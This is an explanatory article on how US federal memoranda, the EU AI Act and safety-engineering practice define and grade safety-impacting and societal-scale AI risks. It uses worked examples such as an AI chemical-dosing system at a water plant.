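# Safety-impacting AI systems: how the category is defined and what assessment it requires

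## What harm, failure and severity mean for an AI system

Safety-impacting AI is a regulatory category for artificial intelligence systems that could seriously hurt people, or damage things a society depends on, if they failed or someone misused them. The US federal government applied the category to its own agencies from 2024 to 2025. The term comes from a 2024 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses it for AI whose output could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. In April 2025 the government replaced it with a broader category, high-impact AI. Other rule-makers have similar categories under other names. Some US states regulate the "catastrophic risk" of the most capable AI models,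 the European Union regulates their "systemic risk", and some AI companies set their own thresholds.

Defining a category of safety-impacting AI systems, whatever its name, means deciding which systems belong in it and what assessment they should undergo. Both decisions depend on the meaning of terms such as hazard, harm and risk, which engineers, lawyers and AI researchers do not always use in the same way.

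### Hazard, harm and risk

A hypothetical water treatment plant supplies 50,000 people and leaves its chemical dosing to an AI system. The system reads sensors for acidity and flow, and it sets the pumps that add sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that helps to remove metals from the water. Such a plant is plausible. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, reports that some industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Public water systems in the United States serve more than 324 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025), and an attacker who manipulates a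 water system's controls could cut off drinking water or wreck equipment.

The basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". At the plant, the hazard is the tank of sodium hydroxide with its pump, which is there even when nothing goes wrong. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as an order to add a hundred times the usual dose. Harm occurs only if people drink the water and burn their mouths and throats.

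Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, which is how bad the harm is if it happens. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. To see why this breakdown is useful, suppose that the AI system orders a grossly excessive dose about once in ten years, and that a separate limiter on the pump fails to block such an order one time in a thousand. Dangerous water then reaches the mains about once in 10,000 years, compared with once in ten years without the limiter. The severity is the same either way, because the water supplies the same 50,000 people.

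The guide leaves open how to combine likelihood and severity. Many analysts multiply them, which gives an expected amount of harm but can hide large differences in severity. If the dosing system has a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of seriously injuring 1,000 people, the expected harm is 0.1 serious injuries a year. A forklift in the plant's yard that seriously injures one worker every ten years has the same expected harm, but only the dosing system could injure enough people in an afternoon to fill the town's hospital. A rule that includes severity as a separate factor, rather than only the product, will treat the two risks very differently.

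The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, describes EU guidelines for consumer products that grade the severity of an injury on four levels, from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death. The grade depends partly on whether the victim can recover, but not on how many people are injured. For AI systems that number matters too, and *Name it to tame it*, a page on AI incidents from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), adds the scope of the harm, its geographic scale, and whether it can recur or be reversed.

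Definitions of harm differ. If the AI system wrongly shuts the plant for two days and nobody falls ill, the shutdown would probably not count as harm under ISO/IEC's definition unless property was damaged. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes any disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure, so the shutdown qualifies. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act counts such a disruption as a "serious incident" only if it is both serious and irreversible, which a two-day stoppage presumably is not. The OECD and the EU also include breaches of fundamental rights. OMB covered those mainly through a related category, rights-impacting AI.

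"Hazard" also has more than one meaning. In the OECD's usage, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the hazard would be the bad order that the limiter blocked, not the tank. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, keeps the engineering sense of a potential source of harm but applies it to a model's capabilities. A model with knowledge of biology is a hazard in the way the tank is, because it is useful in medical research but dangerous if misused. The engineering sense seems clearer because it separates the thing that could do damage from the event in which it nearly did.

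### The model, the system and the use

People use "the AI" to mean a model, the system around it, or a use of that system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or classification, and a system as one or more models combined with other components. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. At the water plant, the model is a trained network that takes in sensor readings and returns a dose. The system also includes the code that turns this dose into a pump setting, the limiter, the alarms and the operator's screen. Removing the limiter would make the system far more dangerous without changing the model.

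The use is the job that the plant's owner gives the system, and the same model can do different harm in different uses. Suppose the owner first runs the dosing model on last year's records to estimate how much sodium hydroxide to buy. A wrong answer wastes money. The owner then shows the model's suggestions to an operator. A wrong answer now affects the dosing if the operator accepts it, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can miss safety-critical information and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Finally, the owner connects the model's output to the pump. CISA advises particular caution with direct control, because a problem can escalate before any operator notices.

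The range is wider still for a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. The same large language model could write letters about late water bills and, with some extra software, rewrite the plant's control logic. CISA finds such models mostly in business offices, where they may work on data exported from the control network. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

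European officials reason in a similar way about "safety components", the AI Act's term for parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission counts an AI system that chooses which areas of farmland to spray with chemicals as a safety component, but not one that forecasts the harvest, because the spraying system might not account for somebody standing nearby. The maker's purpose does not settle whether a system is a safety component. Software that times a lift's doors is one even if its maker wanted only an efficient lift, because a fault could injure a passenger.

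All this favours sorting AI by use, as OMB did. OMB also listed among the sources of risk that someone might repurpose an AI system for a context it was not intended for. But sorting by use is limited because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything that other firms will build on it, and those products inherit the model's capabilities. EU law therefore attaches duties to the most capable models themselves.

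### Malfunction, misuse and harm from a system that works

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. At the plant, this could happen if the town started to draw water from a second river after a dry summer, and that water was more acidic than any in the model's training data. The model's predictions would become less accurate, a problem engineers call model drift, and the doses would be wrong. People might not notice for a while, because each individual dose would look plausible.

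Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a system that does what that person asks. In a similar case, reported without any mention of AI, a hacker raised the sodium hydroxide level at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, by a factor of 100 in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *States Must Include Cybersecurity in Water System Audits, EPA Says* (2023). The change was potentially dangerous but brief, and the authorities said at the time that the plant had other safety measures in place. An AI controller that accepts typed instructions would give an intruder a way to make the same change, even if the pumps, model and software were all working properly.

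Safety engineers use "misuse" more loosely than writers on AI risk, for whom the word on its own nearly always implies an intention to harm. ISO/IEC defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, and the AI Act has a close equivalent. This definition does not require malice, so it covers a night-shift operator who sets an advisory tool to accept its own suggestions to free up time for other work.

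Some harm fits neither description. Suppose the owner instructs the AI system to spend as little as possible on chemicals while keeping every measured value within the legal limits, and the system succeeds. The water becomes slightly more corrosive and, over several years, dissolves lead from the old pipes inside people's houses, where the plant has no sensors. The system has worked as its developer and user intended, and neither meant any harm. Chin distinguishes models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. Chin also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex and tightly connected system combine into an unforeseen disaster even though each part appears to work properly.

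The same thing can happen more slowly when many people use AI at once. If every water company in a region automates its dosing, the region may eventually have no operators who can do the job by hand. Bengio and colleagues call such risks "systemic", meaning that they arise from the way widespread AI changes behaviour and institutions. They point out that EU law uses the word differently, for risks tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

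An assessor needs to distinguish these kinds of harm because each requires different evidence. A long trial of the dosing system under changing river conditions provides good evidence about drift but almost none about sabotage. To assess the risk of sabotage, an assessor would have to examine who can reach the controls and what the system would do for them. An assessor could investigate both and still miss the lead in the pipes, because it results from the goal the owner chose. The kinds of harm sometimes overlap, as when an intruder deliberately causes a malfunction by feeding the model false sensor readings.

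### What a regulatory category does

Properly measuring a system's risk requires a study, which takes time and money. Regulators cannot order a full study of every AI system to find out which ones need it. Instead, they choose features that are easy to identify, such as a system's purpose or the amount of computation used to train a model, and impose duties on systems that have those features.

The legal article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers of AI use in EU law. The law prohibits the top tier, regulates "high-risk" uses tightly, requires mainly transparency from the next tier, and leaves the rest largely alone. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* states the principle as "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation", and includes spam filters and AI in computer games among the many applications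 that face few rules or none.

The EU's label is "risk", which the Act defines in the usual way, as the combination of probability and severity. When a system is being classified, severity is generally easier to judge. Before an AI system starts dosing chemicals at a water plant, anyone can find out how many people drink the water and what the chemicals do to the throat. It is much harder to predict how often the system will err, and finding out is a large part of what an assessment is for. In practice, a category of this kind probably depends more on potential severity than its name suggests.

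Placing a system in the strictest category does not mean that it is unsafe. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what people will tolerate depends on the current values of their society. A dosing system with a good limiter and alert operators may well be safe in that sense, but it can still belong in the category because its good record depends on precautions that somebody has to check.

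OMB's memorandum listed purposes that agencies had to presume safety-impacting, including control of the safety-critical functions of water and wastewater systems. The presumption covered AI that an agency used or expected to use, so it could apply before anyone had measured an error rate. Agencies then had to test the AI in conditions close to real ones, have people who had not developed it review the results, and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the presumption with adequate justification. The rules bound only federal agencies, so they would not have applied to a town's own water company. If a federal agency ran such a plant, using the model for purchasing estimates would most likely have kept it outside the category, while connecting it to the pump would have brought it in.

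## The US federal definition of safety-impacting AI

OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued on March 28, 2024, defined AI as safety-impacting if its output produced an action or was a principal basis for a decision, and that action or decision could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Federal agencies had until December 1, 2024, to bring their safety-impacting AI into line with the memorandum's rules or stop using it.

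### How an output leads to harm

The first half of the definition describes two ways AI can cause harm. In the first, the output directly produces an action, as when software opens a valve without a human decision. In the second, a person makes a decision and the output is a principal basis for it. Because the second case presupposes a human decision-maker, an agency could not take a system out of the category merely by having an employee sign off on its output.

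OMB did not define "principal basis", although it told agencies to apply the test to the particular output. The "a" in "a principal basis" suggests that one decision can have several. Suppose a doctor at a veterans' hospital diagnoses pneumonia from a blood test and an AI system's reading of an X-ray, and would not have made the diagnosis without both. The AI's reading is presumably a principal basis. It probably is not if the doctor has already settled on the diagnosis and looks at the reading out of curiosity. Many real cases will fall between these two, and careful officials could disagree about them.

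The decision or action must also have the "potential to significantly impact" safety. "Potential" sets no minimum probability, so an agency could not exclude a system by showing that it rarely makes mistakes. An "impact" can be good or bad, and OMB's examples include protective systems, such as AI that decides whether to summon first responders. Such a system can do harm by failing to act, and OMB's definition of risks from the use of AI expressly covers software that "silently declines to take an action".

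The word "significantly" is the definition's only limit on how small the harm can be, and OMB attached no number to it. The harms to people that OMB listed include serious injury and bodily harm, to individuals as well as communities, so one serious injury is enough. The definition puts a warehouse robot that could crush one worker's hand in the same category as a dam whose failure could drown a town, and it does not rank one above the other.

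### The four protected things

OMB's list of harms to human life or well-being included death, injury, chemical and biological harms, occupational hazards, harassment, abuse and harms to mental health. Its examples of environmental harm were irreversible or significant damage. Critical infrastructure meant the sectors in a 2013 presidential directive, together with the infrastructure for voting and protecting the integrity of elections. Strategic assets included high-value property and information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

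Parts of the US federal definition go well beyond ISO/IEC's definition of harm, which covers people's health, property and the environment. If an AI tool that sorts documents for public release let a sensitive file through, the release could count as a safety matter even if nobody was physically harmed.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

OMB added a list of 14 purposes that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting, to make the abstract definition easier to apply. Many involve physical control: running the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids or nuclear reactors, moving robots and vehicles, applying kinetic force, and handling hazardous chemicals or industrial waste. Others involve judgement, such as diagnosing patients, detecting weapons, or designing structures that would endanger people if they failed. The list also includes purposes with a less direct link to safety,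 such as enforcing sanctions and trade restrictions, presumably because a wrong decision could let dangerous goods reach a hostile buyer.

The presumption had a lower threshold than the definition. It applied to AI that an agency used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and an output can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. A system could therefore have a listed purpose but not meet the definition. OMB also described the list as incomplete, so agencies had to check all their other current and planned uses of AI against the definition.

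Only the agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, and the officer could not delegate the decision. The decision required a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer then had 30 days to report it to OMB with supporting evidence, and the agency had to publish a summary and certify each year that the decision still held. The officer could instead accept that a system was safety-impacting but grant a waiver excusing it from one or more of the practices that OMB required.

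### Rights-impacting AI

The companion category, rights-impacting AI, covered outputs that serve as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. OMB required the decision or action to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on that person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. Tenant-screening software is one of its examples. The safety-impacting category did not require a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. A dam controller, for example, could drown people downstream without making a decision about any of them. Only the safety definition includes the word "potential".

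Medical uses appear on both lists in identical words. The shared entry includes diagnosis, treatment, the medical functions of devices, suicide-risk assessment and the allocation of care under public insurance. The overlap makes sense because a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient and also keep that patient from getting care. The two categories were therefore never mutually exclusive, and a hospital's system could easily belong to both.

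### Four cases

An AI system that opens and closes a dam's spillway gates for a federal agency is safety-impacting because its output produces an action, a wrong action could flood the valley below, and dams are on the memorandum's list. A controller that only opens the gates at water levels chosen by an engineer could cause the same flood, but the memorandum would not cover it because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-defined rules.

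A suicide-risk screening tool at a veterans' hospital gives each patient a score, and clinicians telephone the patients with the highest scores. The tool takes no action itself, but its score is a principal basis for deciding whom to call. The most serious error is a low score for someone in danger, because nobody then calls that person. The presumption applies under both lists. A chief AI officer might have grounds to rebut it if clinicians interviewed every patient anyway and saw the score only after making their decisions.

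A chatbot that drafts an agency's emails is on neither list, and a poor draft of a routine email endangers nobody. The chatbot would stay outside the category even if it sent the emails itself, because that action could not significantly affect safety. It could fall within the category if staff began to use it for evacuation notices or instructions on taking medicine. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on the draft memorandum, gives a similar example. It explains that the assessment of a text summariser would differ greatly depending on whether an agency used it on news articles or on applications for veterans' benefits.

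The hardest case is a private company's general-purpose model that no agency uses but that could write malware capable of shutting down a power grid. The model falls outside the memorandum's scope, however dangerous it may be, because OMB was instructing agencies about their own uses of AI and addressing the risks of relying on AI for agency decisions and actions. The definition's wording alone could arguably cover the model, since a criminal who ran the malware would be turning the model's output into an action against critical infrastructure.

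If an agency bought access to a model to draft emails, the model's ability to write malware would not make that use safety-impacting. OMB came closest to addressing such capabilities in its procurement advice. It encouraged agencies to require adequate testing and safeguards in contracts for generative AI, particularly for "dual-use foundation models", a term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks.

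### Whether the definition is too broad

Some commenters on OMB's draft thought the definitions would cover harmless uses. Fearnley and Habli (2025), researchers at the University of York, raise a more general worry in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the word "safety" has undergone "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Concepts creep horizontally to cover new kinds of thing and vertically to cover milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It spread horizontally to adults at work and to the internet, and vertically to single or unintentional acts.

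Fearnley and Habli start from the usual meaning of safety in safety science, which is much like ISO/IEC's. They find that in discussions of AI the word has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to emotional well-being. Their argument can also be applied to OMB's memorandum, although they do not do so themselves. Death, injury, pollution and damage to infrastructure all fit the older meaning. Harassment and milder mental health harms look like vertical creep, and the integrity of elections looks like horizontal creep. OMB mostly kept discrimination, one of their main examples of systemic injustice, out of "safety" by putting it in the rights-impacting category.

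Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complaining that the declaration from a 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn that such a broad concept could become useless in practice. But they also think a broad definition helps by drawing attention to harms that engineers used to overlook and by pressing people to specify which harms they mean. They do not decide whether broadening the concept is good or bad overall.

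*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues for adding psychological harm to the scope of AI safety but leaving out systemic harm, largely because safety engineers' methods can be adapted to the first and not to the second. An analyst can put an event such as an abusive reply from a chatbot in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and look for barriers in between. This kind of analysis does not work for systemic harms, which build up over years and depend on politics and economics as much as on any one system. On this view, OMB was right to include mental health. Its inclusion of elections is perhaps defensible too, because people can test voting infrastructure for faults but cannot test for a general loss of trust in democracy in the same way.

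The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) chose a broad definition over two alternatives that commenters proposed. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of consequential uses. OMB rejected the list because agencies do too many different things, and AI changes too quickly, for anyone to write a complete one. Risk also depends heavily on context, according to OMB, so a use that is dangerous at one agency may be harmless at another. Other commenters wanted tiers of risk like those in EU law, but OMB considered a single threshold more streamlined.

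The case against an exhaustive list seems strong, because a broad definition with a narrow exemption makes the agency, which should know most about the system, explain why a listed use is harmless. The case against tiers is weaker, because a single threshold puts the warehouse robot and the dam in the same category, and separating them would require some ranking by severity.

### The merger into high-impact AI

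On April 3, 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The new memorandum merges safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things. Three come from rights-impacting AI: civil rights and privacy, access to goods such as housing and credit, and access to critical government services. The other three are human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets.

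The table compares the safety side of the two memoranda.

| | Safety-impacting AI (M-24-10) | High-impact AI (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Required effect | "Potential to significantly impact" safety | "Significant effect" on health, safety or infrastructure |
| Harm to people | Life and well-being, with mental health and harassment among the examples | Health and safety |
| Environment | One of the four protected things | No mention in the definition |
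| Elections | Part of critical infrastructure | No mention in the definition |
| When the presumption applies | AI controls or significantly influences a listed activity | AI is a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
| Who can rebut it | The chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing to the chief AI officer |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |

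The new definition drops the word "potential", which looks like the largest change, but the memorandum still covers systems that have not yet hurt anyone. Read literally, the definition requires an actual effect, which nobody can observe before an agency starts to use a system. However, the Executive Office of the President also describes high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed", and it tells agencies to consider potential risks when they classify a system.

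The change to the presumption probably matters more, because the presumption now does less to settle doubtful cases. Suppose an AI flood forecast significantly influences when the operators of a federal dam open its gates. Under M-24-10, the agency had to presume that the forecast was safety-impacting, and only the chief AI officer could decide otherwise. Under M-25-21, the presumption doesn't apply until someone has judged that the forecast is a principal basis for the operators' decisions, which is often the hardest question in the definition.

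The list is shorter, with 15 entries instead of the 28 on the two earlier lists. It no longer includes industrial emissions or waste. Robots and vehicles now count only if their movements could cause significant injury, so the warehouse robot stays on the list but a small robot that carries paper around an office may not. AI that controls emissions of a poisonous gas could still qualify because of the danger to human health, but the new definition does not obviously cover damage to a remote wetland. An agency could still treat an election system as critical infrastructure, but it could no longer rely on the explicit wording of M-24-10.

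All four cases keep the same classification under M-25-21. Controlling the dam's gates is a safety-critical function of critical infrastructure, and suicide-risk screening is a form of patient risk assessment, which remains on the list. The email chatbot is still excluded. The model that could write malware is too, because M-25-21 also covers only AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others develop or use on their behalf.

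The merger removed the duplicate medical entry but made the label less informative. OMB had required agencies to identify in their inventories which uses were safety-impacting and which were rights-impacting. "High-impact" applies equally to a dam controller and to software that decides whether a federal employee gets a promotion, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether a failure could kill someone.

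### National security systems

Neither memorandum covers AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence systems. The Biden administration addressed these systems in October 2024 in the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework already used the term "high-impact" for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety.

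Much of the framework's list came from M-24-10. It included every purpose on M-24-10's two lists, as long as the activity took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. The Executive Office of the President added uses more typical of defence and intelligence, such as tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone. It also added work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally be usable in weapons.

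Another entry covered malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, if the software might spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. This comes closer than anything in M-24-10 to covering the model that could write malware. But it applies only to software that an agency operates or deploys, so it would still not cover a private company's model with the same ability.

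The framework appears no longer to apply. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to carry out the 2024 memorandum, so that phrase very likely covers it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the earlier memorandum outdated and criticizes its "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights and privacy.

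NSPM-11 doesn't have its own high-impact list. The White House gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a new policy for national security systems, and told them to keep it as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. A close copy of M-25-21 would narrow the entry on malicious software. Under M-25-21, "non-kinetic" attacks, which would include cyberattacks, are presumed high-impact only if they could cause significant injury to people. If an agency's software shut down a foreign port without hurting anybody, the presumption would not apply, and the agency would have to decide whether the shutdown had a significant effect on critical infrastructure.

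## When a harm is societal in scale

The US memoranda set no minimum number of victims, so AI that could seriously injure one person could share a category with AI that could flood a town. Many researchers and lawmakers want to single out larger harms, which they call societal-scale or systemic. Critch and Russell (2023) distinguish harm on the scale of individual people from harm on the scale of an entire society in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. They cite a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that separately lists harm to systems, such as the financial system or the global supply chain. They also count harm to individuals as societal when it is "sufficiently widespread".

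"Societal scale" can therefore mean an event with many victims, a large total of small harms, or damage to an institution or service that everyone depends on. Three invented cases show how much these meanings differ. At a chemical works, an AI controller opens the wrong valve, and the escaping gas kills 60 people in a day. An AI triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, causes one extra death a year in each of 600 hospitals. A failure in an AI system that screens bank transactions for fraud stops nearly all electronic payments in a country for a month, but nobody dies.

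### Many victims in one event

Regulators of dangerous industries used the term "societal risk" long before today's AI existed. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Its guidance on the safety reports these sites must write, *COMAH Safety Reports*, describes societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

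HSE also considers individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year and treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. But individual risk doesn't measure how many people could die at once. Suppose 500 people live beside a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. That could mean small leaks kill one resident about every 200 years, or an explosion kills all 500 about once in 100,000 years.

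An F-N curve shows the difference. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, the works might have a leak that kills 2 people (once in 1,000 years), a fire that kills 20 (once in 5,000 years) or a gas cloud that kills 80 (once in 10,000 years). All three accidents kill at least 2 people, so at N = 2, F is 13 in 10,000 years. Only the fire and the gas cloud kill 20 or more, so at N = 20, F is 3 in 10,000 years. Only the gas cloud kills 80, so at N = 80, F is 1 in 10,000 years, and beyond that it is zero.

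HSE's criterion is a single point on this graph. Under it, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary works passes, because only the gas cloud could kill that many.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, assumed a line through that point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes to judge accidents of other sizes. An accident with ten times the deaths must therefore be ten times rarer. The limit is 1 in 500 a year for five or more deaths and 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 or more. This weights accidents roughly in proportion to the number of deaths. Some analysts give large accidents more weight because they consider 500 deaths in one accident worse than 500 deaths in separate accidents, but the guidance reports that research had questioned such explicit weighting, and it favours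 using the expected number of deaths.

The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from a political judgement about one site, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the site, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that millions of people use presumably resembles those installations even less.

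The gas escape that kills 60 people is clearly a societal risk in HSE's sense. Whether it was tolerable depends on how likely it was beforehand, which is hard to estimate for a newly trained controller with no operating record. The triage tool's 600 deaths are separate events with one victim each, so no event comes near 50 deaths. If each hospital triages 50,000 people a year, the tool adds about 1 in 50,000 to a patient's risk of death, which is also within HSE's limit for individuals. HSE would still expect reasonable precautions at that level, but neither limit would rule the tool out.

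The payments outage would not appear on an F-N curve because nobody dies. HSE also uses a wider term, "societal concern", which covers public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. A month without payments would cause a lot of all three. HSE accepts that these reactions are harder to quantify, and it has no equivalent of the 50-death criterion for them.

### Small harms that add up

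Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Nobody would notice the small amount in a single meal, but over time it can cause mental health problems, and if enough people have them, institutions that rely on mentally healthy people can break down.

The triage tool's harm is hard to notice for a similar reason. Suppose 100 emergency patients die in each hospital in a normal year. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 10, so no hospital could detect one extra death. Across all 600 hospitals, the normal total would be 60,000, and chance would typically move it by only about 245. An extra 600 deaths would stand out if somebody pooled the figures and could rule out other explanations, such as a bad winter for flu.

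It makes sense to add these deaths together because they have a common cause. If 600 hospitals each made an unrelated mistake, just as many patients would die, but correcting one mistake would save nobody at the other hospitals. The developer of a shared tool could prevent all the deaths with one update, and an assessor could have found the fault once, before any hospital bought the tool. Assessing the tool one hospital at a time would miss most of what makes it dangerous.

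Critch and Russell do not say how widespread a harm must be to count as "sufficiently widespread", and their taxonomy would not provide a threshold, because it sorts societal harms by who is accountable for them. The taxonomy is a decision tree modelled on fault trees, the diagrams that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The first question is whether one identifiable group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, Critch and Russell classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility".

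If a particular group of creators is responsible for the harm, its type depends on what they expected and intended. The harm is "bigger than expected" if they foresaw no major effect on society, and "worse than expected" if they foresaw a major effect but no substantial risk. If they foresaw the risk and went ahead without intending harm, the type is "willful indifference". Deliberate harm is either criminal or state weaponisation, depending on whether the creators mainly acted for a government.

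The triage tool would count as "worse than expected" if its developer didn't know about the deaths, and as "willful indifference" if the developer found out and kept selling it unchanged. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of diffuse responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people later reversed the damage. The payments outage would be similar if several banks' fraud systems had reacted to one another's blocked transactions.

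These distinctions help a regulator decide whom to approach and what to demand, but not whether a harm is large enough to count, because the tree starts from the premise that AI has already caused harm "at a societal scale".

### Damage to what everyone depends on

The EU AI Act includes harm to society in its definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to "the society as a whole". The effects must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on a model and pass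 on the results.

The definition covers all three meanings of societal scale. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. It also says that systemic risks grow with a model's reach. This fits small harms that add up, since a minor flaw in a widely used model can appear in thousands of products. But unlike some US state laws, the definition sets no minimum number of victims, so whether a harm qualifies depends largely on how "significant" is interpreted, as it did under OMB's definition.

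A Code of Practice turns the definition into a list of tasks for the developers who sign it. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system
- cyber offence, the use of AI to attack computer systems
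- harmful manipulation of people

These four are a minimum. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must also list other potential systemic risks from broader types, including risks to public health, public security and societal well-being.

In EU law, "systemic" describes where a risk comes from as well as how large it is. A payments outage fits "disruptions of critical sectors" well, but however long it lasted, it would fall outside the definition if the fraud system were a specialised model that a bank had trained only on its own transactions. The deaths from a specialised triage tool would also fall outside it. If the bank had instead built its system on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the definition might apply, but somebody would have to show that the risk was specific to that model's advanced capabilities.

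### How experts rate the severity of AI risks

An analyst needs a common scale to compare harms as different as deaths and failed payments. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

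The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and the environment. The table shows three of the areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local power cut |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut |
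| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power |

The accident that kills 60 people is at level 3. Each death from the triage tool is also at level 3 if a hospital counts it alone, but the 600 deaths together are at level 4. The scale does not require raters to add up the deaths, so the rating depends on whether they consider one hospital or the whole country.

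The payments outage causes no physical harm, but it could still reach level 5. An economy that produces $4 trillion a year would lose about $100 billion if the outage cost it 30% of one month's output. The outage would then rank above the 600 deaths and alongside an epidemic that killed more than a million people, though few people would accept that the outage is as severe as the epidemic. Saeri and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, another example at level 5, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

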